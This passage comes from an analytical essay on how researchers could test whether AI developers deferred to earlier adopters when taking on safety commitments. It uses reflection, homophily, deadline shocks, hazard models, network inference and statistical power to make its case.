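Original wording doesn't prove independent thought either. A developer can decide to publish a policy purely because its rivals have, and still write every sentence itself. An official can now ask a chatbot to rewrite another state's document in a few minutes, and the result may contain no long run of copied words. Conversely, two officials who give the same chatbot similar instructions may publish similar sentences without reading each other's work. Eleven of the 36 jurisdictions in the schools study say they used AI to some extent in preparing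 their guidance.

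## Testing whether later adopters of AI commitments deferred

A developer deferred if it treated earlier adopters' choices as evidence about the commitment and would have chosen differently without seeing them. Nobody can observe what it would have done in that case, so researchers have to infer it from comparisons. Although several other processes produce the same adoption dates as deference, dates look more promising than wording, because a developer that follows others should become more likely to adopt as the number of adopters grows.

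### The reflection problem

Manski (1993), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, found that researchers cannot tell from people's behaviour whether a group's average behaviour influences its members unless they have prior information about who belongs to which group. Even with that information, they often cannot tell.

Suppose a developer's chance of adopting a commitment is $\gamma r+\beta\bar{y}$, where $r$ is a score for the risk its own models pose, $\gamma$ is the weight on that score, $\bar{y}$ is the adoption rate in its group, and $\beta$ is the strength of the group's influence. Suppose also that every developer in a group has the same risk score.

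| Group | Observed adoption | No influence ($\gamma=0.3$, $\beta=0$) | Strong influence ($\gamma=0.15$, $\beta=0.5$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading developers, $r=2$ | 60% | 60% | 30% from risk + 30% from the group = 60% |
| Smaller developers, $r=1$ | 30% | 30% | 15% from risk + 15% from the group = 30% |

Both accounts fit the data perfectly, and data from more developers of the same two kinds wouldn't help to choose between them. But they predict different effects of policy. If a government raised every developer's own willingness to adopt by 10 percentage points, adoption would rise by 10 points if developers don't influence each other and by 20 if they do, because each developer would also respond to the others.

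Manski's 1991 working paper uses "reflection" to mean that a group's average behaviour roughly mirrors that of its members, so the two resemble each other whether or not anyone is influenced. To separate them, a researcher needs groups that differ on average and whose members also differ among themselves. Cohen-Cole (2004) shows that researchers can also solve the problem when people care about more than one group. For instance, Microsoft might watch both other frontier developers and other sellers of business software, two groups that adopt commitments at different times.

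Relating each developer's decision to what others had done a quarter earlier would avoid the problem only if influence really takes that long. Manski warns about this condition and notes that researchers rarely have evidence on the timing. For AI commitments, the plausible delay ranges from the few hours that Sam Altman took to answer Dario Amodei to the eight months between Anthropic's first policy and Google DeepMind's. Manski also criticises researchers for seldom checking whether people can see the behaviour that supposedly influences them.

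### Companies that watch each other are alike

*Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) starts from a question parents ask: if your friend Joey jumped off a bridge, would you jump too? Joey's friend Ian might jump because Joey inspired him. Or a taste for thrills might lead both of them to jump, and the same taste might have made them friends through a shared love of roller coasters. Or they might both be on a bridge that is collapsing.

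Homophily is the tendency of similar people to form ties. If a researcher can't observe the similarity, one person's action predicts a friend's even when it has no effect on the friend. Leading AI developers watch one another closely, but they also have similar models, staff and legal worries. If they adopt commitments soon after one another, that may be only because they are alike.

Some researchers had hoped to separate influence from similarity by comparing the two directions of a one-sided tie. If Ian names Joey as a friend and Joey doesn't name Ian, influence should run mainly from Joey to Ian, whereas similarity should work equally in both directions. Shalizi and Thomas simulated 400 people who never influenced one another and whose ties depended on a hidden trait. In about 77% of 5,000 runs, the two directions still differed in the way that would suggest influence. So even if small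 developers' decisions track those of large ones more closely than the reverse, that wouldn't be enough to show that the small developers deferred.

A researcher could solve the problem by measuring either every part of the hidden similarity that affects adoption or every part that affects who watches whom. Existing data on social networks are very unlikely to include enough traits for this, according to *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017). The second option may be less difficult for twenty AI companies, since outsiders can find out a fair amount about which ones compete for the same customers and staff.

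### A deadline that looks like contagion

A shock that affects all the companies can make later adopters appear to have deferred to earlier ones, even if the companies have nothing else in common. The sociologist Max Weber gave the example of people who put up umbrellas at the start of a shower because of the rain, not because others did.

Suppose twenty signatories have promised to publish a safety policy. Each has a 5% chance of doing so in any quarter, except in the quarter of the deadline, when the chance is 40%. They pay no attention to one another. On average, this happens:

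| Quarter | Policies already published | Developers without one | New policies | Adoption hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 20.0 | 1.0 | 5% |
| 2 | 1.0 | 19.0 | 1.0 | 5% |
| 3 | 2.0 | 18.1 | 0.9 | 5% |
| 4 (deadline) | 2.9 | 17.1 | 6.9 | 40% |
| 5 | 9.7 | 10.3 | 0.5 | 5% |
| 6 | 10.2 | 9.8 | 0.5 | 5% |
| 7 | 10.7 | 9.3 | 0.5 | 5% |

When the deadline quarter has its own term in the equation, the hazard is 5% both before and after it, which gives no sign that each new policy encouraged the next. Without that term, a researcher who compares the first three quarters with the last four will find that the hazard rose from 5% to about 18% (8.3 expected new policies divided by the 46.5 developer-quarters in which one could have appeared). This rise looks like contagion because a developer without a policy could see about one published policy on average in the earlier period and seven or eight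 in the later one.

Readers could make the same mistake with the real record. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) reports that the development of frontier safety policies has "accelerated significantly" and that over half of them were announced in 2025. Six of those came out in February, the month of the Seoul deadline.

However, adjusting for a deadline can also hide real influence. If some companies published in February because others were about to, the adjustment would attribute their decisions to the deadline too. If all the developers face the same deadline and read the same public list, the number of earlier adopters in any quarter is the same for all of them, so the researcher can't separate its effect from that of the date. The researcher needs developers that could see the list but had no deadline, or that had the deadline but couldn't see the list. Magic, which wasn't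 among the original Seoul signatories, is a rare example of the first kind.

### The drug that doctors seemed to copy

Researchers made a similar mistake in one of the best-known studies of how innovations spread. In the 1950s, sociologists recorded when doctors in four Illinois cities first prescribed tetracycline, a new antibiotic, and concluded that doctors had followed their colleagues. *Medical Innovation Revisited* (Van den Bulte and Lilien, 2001) reanalysed the data on 121 of these doctors, 105 of whom had prescribed the drug within 17 months.

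At first they found contagion too. The odds that a doctor would start prescribing in a given month were two to three times as high if all the colleagues who mattered to that doctor had already started. They then added the number of pages of advertising in three magazines for doctors, which earlier researchers had left out. Lederle, the first company to sell the drug, had budgeted for 105 mailings to every doctor in the country in the first year. Once they accounted for advertising, none of their four measures of contagion had a statistically significant effect.

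Contagion doesn't always disappear under this treatment. *The Role of Targeted Communication and Contagion in Product Adoption* found a contagion effect among doctors in Manhattan that persisted after controls for time, individual salespeople and local conditions. For AI commitments, the equivalent of Lederle's campaign is a government repeatedly asking companies to sign. A study that leaves out these requests will probably find contagion whether or not it exists.

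### A procedure for testing deference

The natural starting point is the hazard model that political scientists use for state policies. For developer $i$ in quarter $t$, a simple version is

$$\operatorname{logit}(h_{it})=a+bR_{it}+cP_{i,t-1}+dD_{it}+e(R_{it}\times P_{i,t-1}).$$

$h$ is the adoption hazard, and the logit function keeps it between 0 and 1. $R$ is the risk from the developer's own models, and $D$ is whether the developer faced a deadline or a request that quarter. $P$ is the share of the companies the developer watches that had visibly adopted by the end of the previous quarter. The researcher has to decide which companies each developer watches before looking at the adoption dates, since Manski showed that this can't be inferred from the dates.

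A positive $c$ suggests that developers follow earlier adopters, but does not show why. A negative $e$ means that a developer's own risk matters less once many others have adopted, as we would expect if developers were deferring.

The estimate of $e$ can be wrong in either direction. Adopters' own characteristics can seem to matter less over time only because the keenest adopters have already left the sample, as with the cities that adopted civil service reform. Characteristics can also seem to matter when they have no effect. In another of Shalizi and Thomas's simulations, people copied randomly chosen contacts, and their fixed traits had no influence on their choices. Because similar people were more often in contact, each kind of person drifted towards one choice, and the trait became a statistically significant predictor. In the run they show, the relationship then reversed. Similarly,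 if developers mostly copy others of their own size, size will predict adoption even if none of them assesses the commitments. Comparing a company's decisions across several commitments, some of which it joined early and others late, helps because many of its traits stay the same.

The best evidence would come from cases where some developers could see earlier choices and others couldn't, for reasons unrelated to their views. If a company agrees to a pledge in November but the host doesn't publish its name until February, developers that follow the company can respond only from February, whereas the publication date shouldn't affect developers moved by a shared worry. A convener could run an even better test by telling a randomly chosen half of its invitees who had already agreed.

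Even that experiment would only show that developers follow one another, not that they defer, because a rival's public signature also makes signing less of a competitive disadvantage and makes abstaining look worse. The convener could test for deference more directly by telling a developer, in confidence, that an organisation it doesn't compete with has decided in favour of the commitment. If that changes the developer's decision, competition and public reputation are poor explanations, though the developer may still want to please the convener.

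In a placebo-date test, the researcher pretends that an earlier adopter acted six months before it did and repeats the analysis. If others appear to respond to the false date, the apparent influence comes from similarity or a common shock. The false date has to fall before any leak, which is difficult to ensure for summits because companies negotiate the texts in private for months. Shalizi and Thomas describe a related check that uses a false influencer, someone just as similar to the follower but with no influence. A company that agreed secretly could serve as the false influencer. If its secret decision predicts others' decisions as well as a public one does, similarity or a common cause is the more likely explanation.

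One test of deference is how developers react when someone publishes a modest but credible criticism of a commitment. Those that relied on others' judgement should reconsider, while those that assessed the commitment thoroughly should mostly know about the weakness already. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) published such a criticism in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored twelve companies' policies on 65 weighted criteria, gave low scores, and found many of the commitments too vague for outsiders to tell whether a company had kept them. But the paper appeared in December 2025, just before California's law took effect, so any change in the companies' behaviour that winter could be a response to the law.

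### Working out who follows whom

The hazard model requires the researcher to know whom each developer watches. Network inference tries to work this out from repeated adoptions. If Oregon repeatedly adopts policies soon after California does, on many unrelated subjects, it becomes plausible that Oregon watches California.

*Persistent Policy Pathways* (Desmarais, Harden and Boehmke, 2015) brought the method to political science using 187 policies in the US states. It used NetInf, an algorithm introduced in *Inferring Networks of Diffusion and Influence* (2010). For each policy, NetInf draws a tree that connects every later adopter to one earlier adopter as its source. It then looks for the set of links that best explains all the trees together. A link gains more support when the gaps between adoptions are shorter and when more policies fit it.

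In their 2014 draft, Desmarais and colleagues inferred a separate network of links between US states for each year from 1960 to 2009. The settings that best predicted later adoptions gave each network 300 of the 2,450 possible links, based on the previous 35 years of data. Only 10% to 20% of the links joined neighbouring states. As an outside check, they searched newspapers for laws "modeled after" those of a named state. States with more links to followers also appeared in more of these stories, with a correlation of 0.70, or about 0.50 on a scale that reduces the weight of New York and California.

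The method also ranked Florida higher for innovation. Earlier rankings put it 12th or 13th, but it was in the top five for nearly every five-year period in the inferred networks. New York and California often never adopted the policies that Florida adopted first, so the algorithm had to attribute later states' adoptions to another source, often Florida. Those states may have been following Florida, but they could also have shared some circumstance with it that New York and California lacked. The algorithm would infer the same link in either case because it can't detect hidden similarities between states.

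Applying NetInf to AI developers would be premature, mainly because it needs more commitments than they have made. Each yearly network of states drew on about 1,900 adoptions of about 120 policies, and the newer database that Boehmke, Brockway and colleagues describe in *SPID* covers 728 policies. Developers have made about eight distinct joint or parallel commitments since 2023, including the Chinese one and the Paris Call. In most of these, many companies signed on the same day, so the algorithm cannot use their signing dates to order them.

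Abrahao, Chierichetti and colleagues (2013), in *Trace Complexity of Network Inference*, worked out how many separate sequences are needed to recover a whole network. In their model, each sequence starts with one actor and spreads only along links. The first two actors must therefore be linked, but each later actor could have followed any of those before it. In the worst case, an algorithm that uses only the first two actors in each sequence is close to the best possible. The number of sequences it needs grows in proportion to $n\Delta\log n$, where $n$ is the number of actors and $\Delta$ is the largest number of links any of them has. For twenty developers with at most five links each, that is about 300 sequences, up to a constant factor.

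Fewer sequences are enough if the network has a simple shape. *Estimating Diffusion Network Structures* (2014) gives conditions under which the number of sequences needed depends mainly on how many true sources each actor has, and grows with the cube of that count. Identifying the sources of a developer that follows four others would take eight times as many commitments as for one that follows two.

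The assumption about the first two actors is also doubtful for AI. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first two frontier safety policies, so the algorithm would treat a link between them as certain. But both may have taken the idea from METR, which isn't a developer and wouldn't appear in the data.

### What twenty developers can show

Even an ideal experiment could miss a large effect if it included few developers. Suppose a convener invites twenty developers to sign a commitment and tells ten of them, chosen at random, who has already agreed. Without this information 30% of developers would sign, and with it 60% would. The usual standard for detecting an effect requires a difference that chance would produce less than 5% of the time. Using Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups, the convener would have only a 12% chance of meeting that standard.

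If the information raised the rate from 20% to 80%, the chance of detecting the increase would still be only 64%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the smaller effect, the convener would need nearly 100 developers, which is probably more than build frontier models.

A hazard model has more rows of data, but the rows in which nothing happens add little. What matters most is the number of adoptions. A standard approximation for the number needed, for an 80% chance of detecting an effect, is

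$$\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2}{q(1-q)(\ln H)^2},$$

where $H$ is the factor by which seeing earlier adopters multiplies the hazard and $q$ is the proportion of cases in which developers could see them. With $q$ at one half:

| Seeing earlier adopters multiplies the hazard by | Adoptions needed |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 191 |
| 2 | 65 |
| 3 | 26 |
| 5 | 12 |

By METR's count, twelve developers had published a policy by December 2025. With twelve adoptions, a researcher could reliably detect influence only if it multiplied the hazard at least fivefold. The deadline might explain the six policies from February 2025. Excluding them leaves six adoptions, and influence would have to multiply the hazard nearly tenfold to be reliably detected.

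These figures are optimistic because they assume that exposure to earlier adopters is uncorrelated with the other variables in the equation. In the tetracycline data, exposure to colleagues had a correlation of 0.68 to 0.80 with Lederle's advertising. A correlation of 0.75 more than doubles the number of adoptions needed.

The same arithmetic weakens the tetracycline result a little. Van den Bulte and Lilien had 105 adoptions. Once they included advertising in the equation, they would have needed between about 100 and 220, depending on the measure, to have an 80% chance of detecting contagion as strong as it had first appeared. Their estimates fell to around zero or below on three of the four measures, which is some evidence that contagion was weak. But a study of AI developers with a tenth as many adoptions could easily find no significant effect even if the effect is large.

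Shalizi and Thomas suggest a test that avoids the problem of hidden similarity by repeatedly splitting people into random halves and using one half's past choices to predict the other's. They warn that its statistical power may be very low even in large networks, and it would be useless for twenty developers.

### Evidence from inside the decision

With so few cases, it makes sense to study each one closely. Manski concluded that data on behaviour are too weak by themselves, and that experiments and people's own accounts of why they acted must remain important.

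Asking people why they adopted something takes care, because how much they seem to have relied on one another can depend heavily on the question. When the original researchers asked the Illinois doctors about tetracycline, 57% said that a drug company's salesman had been the original influence and only 7% named colleagues. When asked about the last source they had heard from before adopting, 28% named colleagues and 5% named salesmen. A developer's head of policy might similarly have first heard of a pledge from a government and then decided after calling a friend at another company.

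Documents written before the decision are better evidence than memories of it. Board papers show what directors read, drafts show what changed after a rival signed, and a convener's emails could show the order in which companies agreed in private. For governments, consultation responses and testimony to legislatures are often public, and the rest may be available through freedom of information requests. The antitrust suit against four AI developers could also make internal documents public if it gets far enough, though a company that fears such a suit has reason not to mention its rivals in its board papers.

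| Finding | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| A favourable assessment, finished before the company knew of any other adopter | Independent judgement |
| An unfavourable assessment, then a decision to sign because better-informed companies had | Deference, probably a cascade |
| A list of signatories and no assessment of the text | Deference, reputation or pressure |
| Staff checked a rival's published reasoning and found it convincing | Learning from evidence, with little deference to the choice itself |
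| A calculation that committing costs less now that rivals have | Payoff interdependence |
| A warning that the company would be the only one missing | Reputation |
| A minister's or large customer's request, with a date | Pressure |

How strongly a finding suggests that a company deferred depends on how much more common it is among companies that deferred than among those that didn't. Suppose a researcher starts by thinking there is a 50% chance that a company deferred. She expects a list of other signatories in the board papers of 80% of companies that deferred and 60% of those that didn't, so finding one raises her estimate only to 57%. She expects a written decision to override an unfavourable assessment in 20% of companies that deferred and 1% of those that didn't, so finding one would raise her estimate to 95%. Failing to find one would lower it only to 45%, because she expects most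 companies that deferred to have no such record.

Tracing can also reveal a route of influence that a company-by-company analysis would miss. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) says that the frameworks promised at Seoul were inspired by those that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted. If the drafters of the Seoul text consulted those documents, the three companies influenced every signatory through it. A company's board that assessed the text on its merits would then be judging its rivals' ideas without deferring to them.

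### The data these tests need

No public dataset has all the information needed to test whether later adopters deferred. Such a dataset would need one entry for each pairing of developer and commitment, including commitments the developer refused or ignored.

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Every eligible developer, including those that declined and those never invited | Without them, nobody can calculate an adoption hazard |
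| Dates of first contact, internal decision and publication | They give the private order as well as the public one, and make placebo tests possible |
| Which earlier choices the developer could see on each date, including through private briefings | It can follow only what it could see |
| Its main competitors and peers, listed in advance | Adoption dates can't show whom it watches |
| Its models' capabilities and test results before it decided | These come closest to its private signal |
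| Deadlines, laws, contracts and official requests that applied to it | They are the common shocks and pressures |
| Advisers, consultants and templates it shared with others | Several adopters may have one source |
| Every version of its policy, with a score for strength | Companies can adopt more or less, and may change their minds |
| Later compliance, revisions and withdrawals | These show who reacts to new evidence |

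The row on advisers is easy to overlook because they would not appear in a list of adopters. Das and Guha include consultants, professional networks, international organisations and campaign groups among those that carry policy ideas from one government to another.

Researchers also have to agree on what counts as adopting. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of the twenty Seoul signatories failed to publish a framework. METR names only six, because it lists IBM and Samsung separately. With so few adoptions, two cases could change the result. A graded score reduces this problem and makes better use of a small sample, because it distinguishes a thin policy from a demanding one. Stelling and colleagues' 65 criteria would be a good basis for the score, as long as the coders don't know which policies came first.

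Twenty developers and eight commitments would give 160 entries, but these wouldn't be independent, because each company appears eight times. If one company's decisions have a correlation of 0.3 with one another, the formula for dependent sources makes the 160 entries equivalent to about 52 independent ones. A convener could recover much of that loss by choosing afresh, for each new commitment, which companies to tell about earlier signatures, then comparing each company's decisions when it was told with its decisions when it wasn't.

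Some of this information probably no longer exists, and companies won't volunteer much of the rest. The private dates are an exception, because a host has to collect the agreements anyway and could record when each one arrived. Britain could do this for the text it hopes to circulate as chair of the G20 in 2027 and publish the dates a year or two later.
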